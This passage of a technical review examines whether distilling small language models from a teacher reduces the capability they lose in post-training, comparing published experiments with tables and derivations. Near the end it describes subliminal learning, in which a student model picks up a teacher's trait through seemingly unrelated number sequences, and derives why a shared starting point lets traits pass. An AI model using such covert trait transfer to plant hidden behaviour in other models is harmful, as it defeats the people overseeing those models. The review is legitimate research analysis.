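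The 13B teacher's students kept more of their recall. Its forward-KL student had the same score after mid-training as the 7B teacher's, but then lost 0.6 points instead of 1.6. On MMLU, by contrast, the 7B teacher's students kept more. The reversal could reflect a real difference between kinds of knowledge, but a one-point gap on three tests may also be noise.

#### Mathematics

All the students improved on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The next-token student gained the most, rising from 40.4 to 67.0, but it also started with the most failures. The forward-KL student with the 7B teacher rose from 57.8 to 76.2, and the reverse-KL student from 62.1 to 73.8. Failures fell by 45% for the next-token student, almost the same as the 44% for the forward-KL student, and by 31% for the reverse-KL student.

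SFT lowered the forward-KL student's score by 3.1 points and the reverse-KL student's by 4.4, but raised the next-token student's by 4.8. DPO then more than made up for the two losses, and reinforcement learning raised the scores further, so the losses don't show in the totals. As suggested earlier, the same may have happened with Minitron's mathematics scores.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

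He and colleagues test significance with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the test questions and checks whether one model still beats another. This accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not for random variation between training runs. They report no repeat runs with different random seeds, so each table row seems to describe a single student.

Chance variation between training runs could be large. In the second round of reinforcement learning, the switch-distillation student with the 13B teacher gained 4.4 points on MMLU, while no other student gained more than 2.0. There is no obvious reason for that gain, so a difference of about 4 points between two single runs is not very reliable. The next-token student and the 7B teacher's forward-KL student differ by only 4.0 points in capability lost in post-training. The reverse-KL student's 7.4-point advantage is less likely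 to be due to chance.

Agreement between the students partly makes up for the lack of repeated seeds. Counting a fourth distillation method that the tables above leave out, He and colleagues trained eight distilled students this way, and seven had a smaller MMLU drop than the next-token student. But all eight comparisons use the same next-token run, so if that run went unusually badly in reinforcement learning, distillation would look protective in every comparison. Repeating the next-token run a few times would strengthen the result with the least extra compute.

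The students reached similar levels of alignment. On IFEval, an instruction-following test, the next-token student scored 62.1, while the students distilled from the 7B teacher scored 64.7 with forward KL and 61.6 with reverse KL. By this measure, learning less from post-training doesn't explain why the distilled students lost less on MMLU.

The bigger difficulty is applying the result to the released models. These students learned from a teacher for only 60 billion tokens, after 4 trillion without one, whereas Gemma 2's small models had a teacher throughout pretraining. He et al. also trained 1B students from random starting weights for 100 billion tokens, and moderate forward-KL distillation improved both their reasoning and their factual recall. These students are the most like Gemma 2, but the post-training results cover only the mid-trained ones.

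Minitron is a closer match, since NVIDIA also distilled for a relatively short time (94 billion tokens for the 4B models) after a long pretraining run. But NVIDIA distilled right after removing part of the network, and used only the distillation loss. The students here are also smaller than all of these models except Llama 3.2 1B, and their teachers were instruct models, which may have passed on some assistant behaviour before post-training began.

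### Sensitivity to changes in the weights

If the smaller MMLU losses are real, the best-tested explanation for differences in forgetting is that some base models tolerate changes to their weights better than others, whatever the changes are for.

Longer pretraining can reduce that tolerance. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-1B. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this "catastrophic overtraining" to the weights becoming steadily more sensitive to changes.

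By that reasoning, Llama 3.2 1B should be very fragile, because Meta trained it on up to 9 trillion tokens. Yet İrsoy and colleagues found that its average score rose by 2.2 points in post-training. Something in Meta's recipe may have offset the effect of such long training. It could be distillation, but it could also be the inherited weights or cautious post-training settings.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied what makes a model sensitive. Let $\theta$ be the base model's weights and $\Delta$ the change that post-training makes to them. After long pretraining, the slope of the pretraining loss is close to zero, so the rise in that loss depends mainly on its curvature:

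$$\mathcal{L}(\theta+\Delta)-\mathcal{L}(\theta)\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}H\,\Delta=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^{2}\,\kappa$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is the distance the weights move, and $\kappa$ is the curvature in the direction they move. High curvature is also called sharpness. The damage is proportional to the curvature and to the square of the distance. A base model can therefore lose less either because post-training moves its weights a shorter distance or because the loss is flatter around them.

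Watts and colleagues used an existing method called sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) to find flatter regions of the loss surface. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours weights that still work well when changed slightly, but roughly doubles the computation per step.

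In 60-million-parameter models, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 after ordinary pretraining but only 0.1 after SAM, when both had learned the code equally well. The advantage remained when the base models had the same pretraining loss. Watts and colleagues also found lower curvature along the direction of fine-tuning in the SAM models. The formula usually overestimated the damage, most of all for models with long ordinary pretraining, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as an exact prediction.

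Their larger experiment is very similar to the one with distilled students. It also started from OLMo-2 1B after 4 trillion tokens and mid-trained it for 50 billion tokens, with either the usual optimizer or SAM. The resulting base models had almost the same average scores, 43.2 and 42.9. After fine-tuning on MetaMath, a mathematics dataset, the SAM model lost 31% less of its benchmark performance than the other model. It lost 22% less with another mathematics dataset and 35% less with Tülu 3, a set of general instructions, but no less with a dataset about music.

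A short change near the end of training can therefore reduce a 1B model's later losses by about a third, with no change to its alignment data and almost none to its base score. This makes the rival explanation considerably more believable, but it doesn't show that distillation works in the same way. Watts and colleagues didn't train any distilled models, and they tested supervised fine-tuning, not the reinforcement learning that caused most of the MMLU loss in the other experiment.

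Whether distillation leads to flatter weights is conjecture, and there are arguments both ways. The teacher's graded targets don't require the student to put all its probability on one word, which might lead to less extreme weights. But they also remove some of the randomness in training, since the student is no longer trained towards only "cup" in one sentence and only "mug" in the next. Watts and colleagues cite work in which large training steps act like noise in the targets and lead to features that generalize better. If such noise also helps a model reach flat regions, removing it could make a distilled model more fragile.

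Distillation could also reduce the capability cost by letting a developer stop training sooner, before the weights became so sensitive. The forward-KL student with the 7B teacher matched the next-token student's final reasoning average after 5 billion tokens of mid-training instead of 60 billion. But Google and Meta trained their small models on trillions of tokens, so shorter training can't explain why those models lost so little.

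### Facts learned late

For factual recall, He and colleagues tested why distillation added less during mid-training. Let $s$ be the student's probability for the correct next token and $t$ the teacher's. At a temperature of 1, the upward push on the correct token's raw score is

$$g_{\text{next-token}}=1-s,\qquad g_{\text{forward KL}}=(1-\alpha)(1-s)+\alpha(t-s)$$

If the student gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.2, next-token training pushes the answer up with a strength of 0.7. With $\alpha=0.5$, the blended loss pushes it up with a strength of 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.3. The teacher's half of the loss pushes the answer down because the student already gives it a higher probability than the teacher does.

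When He and colleagues calculated this for real recall questions, distillation's push fell to about half the strength of next-token training's where the 7B teacher was least certain, which was also where the student had the most left to learn. By the end of pretraining, the student knew 67% of the facts in the fifth where the teacher was most certain and only 5% in the fifth where it was least certain.

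This explains the recall scores before post-training. A further guess is that the facts a model learns last may be the ones it forgets first, which would explain the scores afterwards. The next-token student learned more of these late facts and then lost more. The guess fits three students whose scores returned to their levels from before mid-training, but not the 13B teacher's students, which kept more than half of their gains. Testing it would require tracking individual questions through post-training, which the published averages don't allow.

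The size of the recall effect may also depend on the teacher and the data. Yuan, Li and Xu (2026), in *Let the Data Decide*, continued training a 24-billion-parameter student on 100 billion tokens, with and without a base model as teacher. With distillation, the TriviaQA score was slightly higher (55.5 against 54.7) and scores on hard mathematics were lower, both the reverse of the OLMo-2 pattern. But they had already distilled the student on 1.4 trillion tokens while pruning it from DeepSeek V3, so more distillation may have added little.

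### Less left to learn

A distilled model might also lose less capability because post-training has less to change. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) describes in detail how distillation changes a base model. Lu and Liu trained 1.7B students from random weights on 50 billion tokens, using teachers that varied in size and amount of training. They scored only base models, so they did not directly measure the capability cost of post-training.

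Distillation helped most where an ordinary student was uncertain, lowering perplexity by about 4–12% on the hardest tokens but by no more than about 1% on easy ones. Most of the students whose predictions improved also became less certain overall. This is some evidence against the idea that distilled models keep their answers through post-training because they are more confident in them, although Lu and Liu did not measure confidence on particular benchmark questions.

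They also found that a stronger teacher could produce a weaker student. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the 1.7B teacher raised its student's benchmark accuracy by 4.3% relative to ordinary training, the 3.8B teacher by 3.5% and the 8B teacher by 2.8%. A similar mismatch between teacher and student may explain why the 13B OLMo-2 teacher produced weaker students than the 7B one. It less clearly explains why those students also lost more on MMLU afterwards.

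Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2026) found in *Distilled Pretraining* that distilled models have much better test-time scaling, meaning that they benefit more from extra computation when answering, such as making several attempts. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces it. If a distilled model already produces more correct answers, reinforcement learning might need to change its weights less, which would make $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ smaller in the formula above.

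The same paper found that distillation made models worse at in-context learning, particularly the kind that depends on induction heads, which are parts of a network that recognise a repeated pattern and continue it. A distilled base model may therefore make poor use of the worked examples in a few-shot test. Its base score would then understate its ability, and the measured capability cost would be too low.

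Evidence that distilled models do better with more attempts is also mixed. After mid-training, the distilled OLMo-2 students solved more mathematics problems than the next-token student at every number of attempts tested, up to 64. But when Yuan and colleagues allowed 128 attempts at each MATH-500 problem, their next-token student solved 84.4% and their distilled student solved 68.4%, hardly more than the 68.0% it solved before this training.

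The OLMo-2 scores allow a rough check of whether students with less to learn also lost less. In the first round of reinforcement learning, these were the changes on GSM8K and MMLU:

| | GSM8K gain | MMLU loss |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| Forward KL, 7B teacher | 16.3 | 7.8 |
| Reverse KL, 7B teacher | 13.4 | 3.5 |
| Switch, 7B teacher | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| Forward KL, 13B teacher | 12.0 | 10.9 |
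| Reverse KL, 13B teacher | 10.0 | 11.6 |
| Switch, 13B teacher | 8.9 | 8.6 |

Among the next-token student and those with a 7B teacher, the less a student gained in mathematics, the less it lost on MMLU. The students with a 13B teacher don't fit this pattern. The reverse-KL student gained only 10.0 points in mathematics but lost more on MMLU than any other student, so learning less can't fully explain the smaller losses.

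## Experiments that keep the base model fixed and vary how it is aligned

The most direct test of Premise 3 would be to align one copy of a small base model by distillation and another directly, then compare the two on capability tests. Nobody seems to have published this test for general assistant behaviour in a small model.

Some experiments compare distilled and direct alignment but mostly measure the student's behaviour. Others measure what a student forgets, but train it on mathematics, science or code. In several of those, students lost more capability from training on a teacher's written answers than from reinforcement learning, the opposite of what Premise 3 predicts. On-policy distillation did better, though the result depended heavily on the teacher.

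### Comparisons of assistant behaviour

Askell and colleagues made an early comparison using the same 14 example conversations in two ways. They trained some models directly on the conversations, which counts as direct alignment because people wrote them. They trained others by context distillation from a 52-billion-parameter model prompted with them. The distilled models were better at choosing the more helpful, honest or harmless of two responses on about 200 questions. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added a short prompt with two example conversations.

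They also tested the distilled models on LAMBADA, where a model must predict the last word of a passage. Distillation lowered the score slightly at every model size, and small models lost no more than large ones. But changing the layout of the passages changed scores much more than distillation did, and the comparison left out the models trained directly on the conversations.

The small loss may also be partly due to the training text, half of which was ordinary pretraining data. The models therefore kept training on old material while they learned the new behaviour. A developer can also mix such data into direct alignment.

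*DISTILLM-2* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a more recent recipe on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2-1.5B. It replaced the SFT step before DPO with distillation, using larger instruct models from the same families as teachers and 50,000 prompts from a public chat dataset. The distillation loss raises the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's responses and lowers the probability it assigns to its own weaker ones. The table gives the percentage of responses that a GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini judge preferred to GPT-3.5's, averaged over two sets of instructions.

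| Student | Step before DPO | Win rate before DPO | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | SFT | 20.0 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Distillation | 53.1 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SFT | 21.7 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Distillation | 69.3 | 76.3 |

Both students did better with distillation alone than with SFT and DPO together. But Ko and colleagues report no knowledge or reasoning scores for these models, so we can't tell how much capability the students lost under either recipe. The distilled students also seem to have gone through SFT first, which would give them more training than the others. Even with capability scores, the two Gemma models would be hard to compare, because their win rates differ by 30 points after DPO.

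The same paper describes a case where distillation did harm. An earlier method, which used the teacher as the reference model in DPO, lowered the probability of the student's own responses so much that the student often wrote degenerate sentences. Ko and colleagues interpret this as a loss of what the student had learned in pretraining.

### Aligning before or after distillation

Cha and Cho ask whether to align a larger model and then distil it, or distil first and align the small student directly. Their argument starts from the usual objective in RLHF:

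$$J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If distillation has made a desirable response $y$ very rare, the student seldom writes it, so the reward model can seldom reward it. Even when the student does write it, making it common incurs a large penalty, which grows without limit as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ approaches zero.

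The penalty is less severe for responses that are merely rare. The model that maximizes $J$ gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$. If distillation makes a response ten times rarer, an extra reward of $\beta\ln 10$ makes up for it. With the $\beta$ of 0.7 that Cha and Cho used for language models, the extra reward is 1.6 points on a scale that reaches about 8.5. Sampling looks like the bigger obstacle, because a response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear about once in 156 batches of 64.

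Cha and Cho also argue that DPO gives almost no training signal for a preferred response that the reference model considers very unlikely. Their derivation assumes that the model being trained already gives the preferred and rejected responses about equal probability. But DPO training normally starts at the reference model, where every pair gets the same signal. If the preferred response starts out 100 times less likely than the rejected one, the signal falls to a tenth of its initial strength once training has multiplied the ratio of preferred to rejected probability by about 67, when the preferred response is still less likely. DPO therefore favours behaviours the student already has, but the effect is milder than they suggest.

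The first tests used points in a plane, and later tests used language. The true distribution had eight clusters, and the goal was to produce points from one of them. A larger model could represent six clusters and a distilled one only three or four. Before any alignment, the six-cluster model produced more than twice as many points in the highest-reward region as the three-cluster model. Over 20 runs per setting, aligning the larger model first nearly always led to higher reward and more accurate samples. Training the distilled model for longer did not close the gap.

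For the language experiment, Cha and Cho treated text from SmolLM2-1.7B as the true distribution. They trained a 360M model on 10 million samples of it, and a 135M student on samples from the 360M model. Text received a high reward if it was likely under another 135M model, which was trained on less varied samples. They then either aligned the 360M model and distilled it into a 135M student, or aligned the 135M student directly.

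They measured three things in the finished students:

- **Reward:** the average score of the student's text.
- **Target precision:** how likely the reward-defining model found that text.
- **Recall:** how likely the student found text from the 1.7B model.

With reinforcement learning, aligning first gave higher reward, precision and recall. With DPO, it gave higher reward and precision but slightly lower recall. Each result is an average of three runs and is shown only in plots.

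This comparison is close to the contrast in Premise 3 but lacks benchmark scores. Recall comes closest to measuring retained capability, because it falls when a student gets worse at predicting ordinary text. By that measure, distilled alignment preserved more than reinforcement learning did and slightly less than DPO. But all the text began with the prompt "The", so the results are weak evidence about mathematics or factual knowledge.

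The result may not apply to Gemma 2 either. Cha and Cho's student models learned from sampled text, and the sampling settings made rare words even rarer. Gemma 2's small models learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which keep unlikely continuations in the training target. They may therefore have lacked fewer behaviours that direct alignment would need to recover.

### How a teacher could preserve or damage capability

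Distillation could do less damage to a model's existing abilities than reinforcement learning because a teacher can give a target for every token, while reinforcement learning often gives one score for a whole response. With detailed targets, a student can change the few words that matter and leave the rest alone. But the student also learns the teacher's vocabulary, formatting and habits, including those unrelated to good behaviour. If the teacher's answers depend on knowledge or reasoning the student lacks, training may disturb the student's existing abilities without adding new ones.

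In off-policy distillation, the student trains on text the teacher wrote, which may be very different from anything the student would write. One-hot targets train the student to reproduce every word of that text. The tea example shows how much the choice of teacher can matter. In this example, "cup" and "mug" are both acceptable endings and "river" is not. The last column is the KL divergence of each target from the student's starting probabilities.

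| | cup | mug | river | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Target from the student's own acceptable answers | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Target from the earlier teacher's acceptable answers | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Target from a teacher that always writes "mug" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.61 |

All three targets give acceptable answers every time. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that keeping only the student's own acceptable answers gives the smallest possible divergence for a perfect score. A teacher with preferences similar to the student's adds almost nothing to that divergence, while the teacher that always writes "mug" makes it more than four times as large.

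On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text, so it should cause less damage than off-policy distillation from the same teacher. But the student still learns to match the teacher's distribution, so a very different teacher can change it a lot.

### Teacher-written answers or reinforcement learning

Shenfeld and colleagues tested these ideas on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained. They trained it on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, with either SFT or reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. DeepSeek R1 wrote the SFT answers for mathematics and GPT-4o wrote them for chemistry, so for those subjects the comparison is between off-policy distillation and direct training.

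They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. They measured forgetting with six tests of other abilities, including MMLU, HellaSwag, IFEval and programming. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no change on these tests, while SFT caused substantial losses at similar levels of new skill. The contrast was largest in mathematics. The scores appear as plotted curves, so there is no exact figure for the difference. Reinforcement learning also preserved more of the models' other abilities in several other comparisons that *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) reviews.

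Reinforcement learning differs from SFT mainly in that the model trains on its own answers and also learns from wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately with two more methods on the chemistry task. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. Adding wrong answers to off-policy training helped little. The source of the training text therefore seems to matter more than learning from wrong answers.

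They also found that forgetting tracked the KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on the new task. That divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment. In the image experiment, SFT on labels chosen to minimize the divergence led to even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning did as well as that model. So off-policy distillation can cause little forgetting if the teacher stays close to the student.

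These results are evidence against Premise 3 for teachers as different from the student as DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. They are weaker evidence about RLHF because the proof covers binary rewards, whereas a reward model can keep giving higher scores as the student moves further away. OpenLLaMA-3B lost reading and translation ability when trained on its own highest-scoring responses, so using the student's own text doesn't guarantee a small capability loss.

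### Five methods applied to the same base models

In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) come closer to the ideal design because they start from base models and report scores before and after training. They trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested them on seven other benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and two tests of factual recall. Each figure is the capability cost on those seven benchmarks, averaged over two training runs, with the change in mathematics scores in brackets.

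| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on written solutions | 1.0 (−2.4) | 4.5 (+9.8) | 2.9 (+14.9) | 2.8 (+16.0) |
| Reinforcement learning | −1.0 (+5.2) | −0.2 (+6.5) | −0.7 (+10.0) | −0.8 (+14.1) |
| On-policy distillation, Qwen3-14B base teacher | 0.9 (+2.8) | 1.3 (−0.8) | −0.2 (+1.3) | 1.1 (+0.2) |
| On-policy distillation, same-size teacher trained by SFT | 0.2 (−3.7) | 2.7 (+2.2) | 2.2 (+8.9) | 4.1 (+13.0) |
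| On-policy distillation, same-size teacher trained by reinforcement learning | −1.4 (+6.1) | 0.2 (+6.2) | 0.0 (+10.8) | −0.8 (+14.2) |

The written solutions apparently come from DeepSeek R1, which would make the SFT row off-policy distillation. If Xu and colleagues used the full test sets, the standard error of each capability cost is at most about 0.6 points, so the SFT losses of the three larger models are well beyond what chance would explain. The results show no loss from reinforcement learning in any model.

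The last two rows use the same on-policy method, with teachers and students that started from the same base model. Students lost up to 4.1 points when their teachers were trained with SFT, but almost nothing when their teachers were trained with reinforcement learning. Training on text the student wrote itself therefore did not prevent losses when the teacher had already drifted.

A more capable teacher didn't help either. Qwen2.5-7B lost only 0.2 points when it learned from a copy of itself trained by reinforcement learning, but 2.7 when it learned from the Qwen3-8B base model, which had higher general scores than that copy. Xu and colleagues suggest that a teacher from a different pretraining run passes on many preferences unrelated to the task.

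Gemma 2's teacher was larger than the small models and already post-trained. Xu and colleagues also tried larger teachers that had first been trained on mathematics. These concentrated the student's changes more on mathematics than larger teachers without that training did. Those trained by reinforcement learning preserved other abilities better than those trained by SFT. If the same holds for assistant behaviour, Gemma 2's capability cost depends partly on how Google aligned the teacher, which it doesn't disclose.

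Reinforcement learning can reduce capability more than it did in the Qwen experiments. In the OLMo-2 experiment by He et al., one round lowered some students' MMLU scores by 10 points or more. The difference may come from the models, the training settings or the SFT and DPO that came before reinforcement learning, so the Qwen results can't be generalized to all direct alignment.

### When distillation beat reinforcement learning

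The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) contains the best-known result favouring distillation. Alibaba's Qwen team continued training an 8B model, which had already been trained on teachers' responses, with either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation, using only mathematics and programming prompts. AIME is a mathematics competition, and MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU.

| | AIME 2024 | MMLU-Redux | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
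|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0 | 86.4 | 55.6 | |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 86.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| After on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 88.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation produced higher scores with a tenth of the computing time. Neither method lowered the MMLU-Redux score, which is a limited check on retention because the benchmark covers many subjects outside the training prompts. But both models had already been through off-policy distillation, so the experiment has no arm with purely direct training. The base model's MMLU-Redux score of 76.2 isn't a comparable baseline, because the team tested base models without the long written reasoning that the post-trained models use.

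A larger teacher also makes the result harder to interpret. The distilled student may have scored higher on MMLU-Redux because it kept more of its own knowledge or because it picked up some of the teacher's. Either would lower the measured cost, but only the first would mean the student forgot less.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) largely avoids this problem because the teacher is the model itself, with feedback on its attempts added to the prompt. After training on programming problems, the on-policy version balanced learning and forgetting better than standard reinforcement learning, judged by IFEval, MMLU-Pro and a test of open-ended chat. SFT on the same teacher's successful answers taught the model less and made it forget more. This supports a narrower version of Premise 3, in which on-policy distillation from a very close teacher can preserve more than direct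 training.

### The effect of the learning rate

Most of these comparisons between off-policy and on-policy training change several things at once, often the loss and learning rate as well as the text. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied the three separately in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. In their main experiments, they gave Llama 3.1 8B extra training in medical reasoning, science and arithmetic, then used it to teach Llama 3.2 1B those tasks.

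Average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower of two learning rates, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times higher. The source of the text made little difference to forgetting, and in the arithmetic task off-policy students forgot slightly less in nearly every matched comparison. Accuracy on the new tasks was also about the same, at 72% for the best on-policy students and 73% for the best off-policy ones. Students trained with forward KL reached about the same accuracy at either rate, even though they forgot more at the higher one.

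*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) similarly found that ordinary SFT was highly competitive with on-policy self-distillation when its settings were chosen to balance learning new skills against retaining old ones. Choosing settings only for the new skill could cause severe forgetting with either method.

Shenfeld and colleagues tried several learning rates, and SFT still caused more forgetting. The difference in teachers may explain the disagreement. Shenfeld's team used answers from unrelated models, whereas Meta had made Llama 3.2 1B from Llama 3.1 8B. A student that starts so close to its teacher should need to change less. But Piskorz and colleagues found the same main pattern with Qwen2.5 models, so the pattern probably doesn't require a shared history like Llama's.

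These results make it quite plausible that Llama 3.2 1B would lose little capability under alignment distillation, provided Meta used a close teacher and a low learning rate. They don't show that it would have lost more under direct alignment, because every student in the experiment had a teacher. The gap of 10 points or more between learning rates is also far larger than most of the differences between released models that alignment distillation is supposed to explain.

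## When pretraining distillation already carries alignment

In the two-by-two comparison, pretraining distillation and alignment distillation are separate choices, but they are no longer separate if the pretraining teacher was already post-trained. That teacher's probabilities reflect assistant behavior, so a student that learns to match them picks up some alignment before its own post-training begins.

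This can happen even if the training text contains no conversations with an assistant. Suppose a web page is a list of quiz questions, and one of them is "What is the capital of Australia?" The next line is another question. For simplicity, treat each possible continuation as a single token, with these invented probabilities:

| | Another question | The answer | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target in next-token training | 1 | 0 | 0 |
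| Target from a base teacher | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Target from an instruct teacher | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The text is the same in all three rows, but only the instruct teacher trains the student to follow every question with an answer. On most ordinary text, such as the middle of a news article, the two teachers' predictions would probably be very similar. They should differ most around questions and requests, which are common in the material developers choose for mid-training. In He and colleagues' mid-training mixture, for example, the instruct teachers made some of their most confident predictions on the instruction-following data.

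### A base score that already includes post-training

An instruct teacher can make the capability cost look smaller without preserving any capability. Let $D$ be the full effect of post-training on a score, counted as a loss, and let $f$ be the share of that effect that reaches the student early, through its pretraining teacher. If the finished model is the same either way, the measured cost is

$$C=(1-f)\,D$$

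The scores below are invented, with $f=2/3$.

| Test | Pretraining teacher | Score before post-training | Score after post-training | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | Base | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Factual recall | Instruct | 56 | 54 | 2 |
| Multiple choice | Base | 50 | 56 | −6 |
| Multiple choice | Instruct | 54 | 56 | −2 |

Both students finish at 54 on factual recall. The instruct teacher's student appears to lose a third as much in post-training because it had already lost 4 points before its base score was measured.

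Gains from post-training also shrink. If post-training mainly teaches a model to handle multiple-choice questions, a student that already learned this from its pretraining teacher will improve less. An instruct teacher therefore moves the measured cost closer to zero, whether post-training would have lowered scores or raised them. This would help explain why a model's scores barely change in post-training, but not a large gain like Gemma 2 2B's 3.9 points on MMLU.

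Comparing finished scores avoids this mistake too, but it requires two students that differ only in which version of the teacher they copied.

An instruct teacher also makes it harder to compare distilled and direct alignment. A student that learned from one in pretraining and was then aligned directly has already received some alignment through distillation, so comparing it with a student whose alignment was distilled would probably understate the effect of alignment distillation.

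### Which teachers had already been post-trained?

He and colleagues write that developers increasingly use post-trained models as teachers, and cite Gemma 3 and Muse Glimmer as examples from leading laboratories. Muse Glimmer is a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released in August 2026. The developers' own descriptions don't confirm either example.

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* mentions a large instruction-tuned teacher only in its section on post-training. The pretraining section explains how Google used a teacher's probabilities but doesn't identify the teacher. For each token, Google sampled 256 entries from the teacher's distribution, set the rest to zero and rescaled what remained. This sampling would not remove the habits of an instruction-tuned teacher, because if the draws are independent, even a token with a probability of 1% has a 92% chance of being in the sample.

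Meta's announcement of Muse Glimmer, which IT-Online reprinted, says the model was pretrained by logit distillation on the outputs of a larger model, Muse Spark, with a data mix similar to the teacher's. The model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, says only that the model was "distilled from Muse Spark". Neither specifies whether the teacher was Muse Spark's base version or the finished assistant. Meta employs He and several of He's co-authors, so they may know more than the company has published. Meta's list of released files includes no base version of Muse Glimmer, so outsiders can't calculate its capability cost.

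The three families in question are no better documented:

| Student | Pretraining teacher | Had the teacher been post-trained? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Not named; probably Gemma 2 27B for the 9B model | Not disclosed |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Not disclosed; probably not |
| Minitron 4B | Nemotron-4 15B | Probably not |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | Llama 3.1 8B after teacher correction | Probably not |
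| MN-Minitron-8B | Mistral NeMo 12B after teacher correction | No, NVIDIA started from the base version |

The guess about Llama 3.2 is based on model names. Meta calls its base models "Llama 3.1 8B" and "Llama 3.1 70B" and adds "Instruct" for the post-trained versions, but people often use the short names for both. Teacher correction is another reason to expect little assistant behaviour in the later Minitron models. It gave the teachers about 100 billion more tokens of ordinary next-token training, which would have weakened any such behaviour they had.

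Gemma 2's 9B and 27B models gained about equally in post-training, though only the 9B had a teacher in pretraining. If an instruct teacher had already moved much of post-training's effect into the 9B's base score, the 9B should have changed less than the 27B. This comparison is too rough to rule out a modest effect.

The problem is more serious for the OLMo-2 experiment, where all the teachers were instruct models. He et al. report that these made better teachers than the corresponding base models, but they did not study the effect of teacher post-training in detail. They also tested instruction following only after the students' own post-training, so we can't tell from their scores how much assistant behaviour the students had already learned.

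The distilled students' smaller gains in mathematics would make sense if they had already learned some of what post-training teaches, although their higher starting scores could also explain the difference. So the best evidence that earlier distillation protects a small model may partly reflect alignment distillation at an earlier stage. Repeating the experiment with the base versions of the same teachers would help separate these two effects.

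### Inherited weights as a second channel

Llama 3.2 and Minitron students also received weights from a larger model through pruning. If that parent had been an instruct model, the remaining weights could have carried over some of its behaviour before distillation began. A developer can rule this out by naming the exact parent. *Ministral 3*, for example, identifies the pruned model as Mistral Small 3.1 Base.

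Weights from a base parent might still matter in a less obvious way. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from seemingly unrelated data. In one example, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts it, they prompted a teacher to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then fine-tuned a student on those numbers. The student sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

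#### Why a shared starting point could matter

Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation relies on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. A simplified version needs only a few steps. Let both start at $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's weights then change by a small amount $\Delta$ as it acquires a trait. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on some piece of text respond to small changes in its weights. If the student takes one training step toward the teacher's outputs on that text, with squared error as the loss and a learning rate of $\eta$, its weights move by

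$$\delta=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta^{\top}\delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2}\ge 0$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's change. It points partly toward that change whenever the change has any effect on the outputs for this text, even if the text is a list of numbers.

A pruned student breaks the assumption. Its outputs already differ from the teacher's by some error $r$, caused by the missing parts of the network, and it has its own response matrix $K$. With $\Delta_k$ for the part of the teacher's change that falls on the surviving weights, the same calculation gives

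$$\Delta_k^{\top}\delta=\eta\,(K\Delta_k)^{\top}(r+J\Delta)$$

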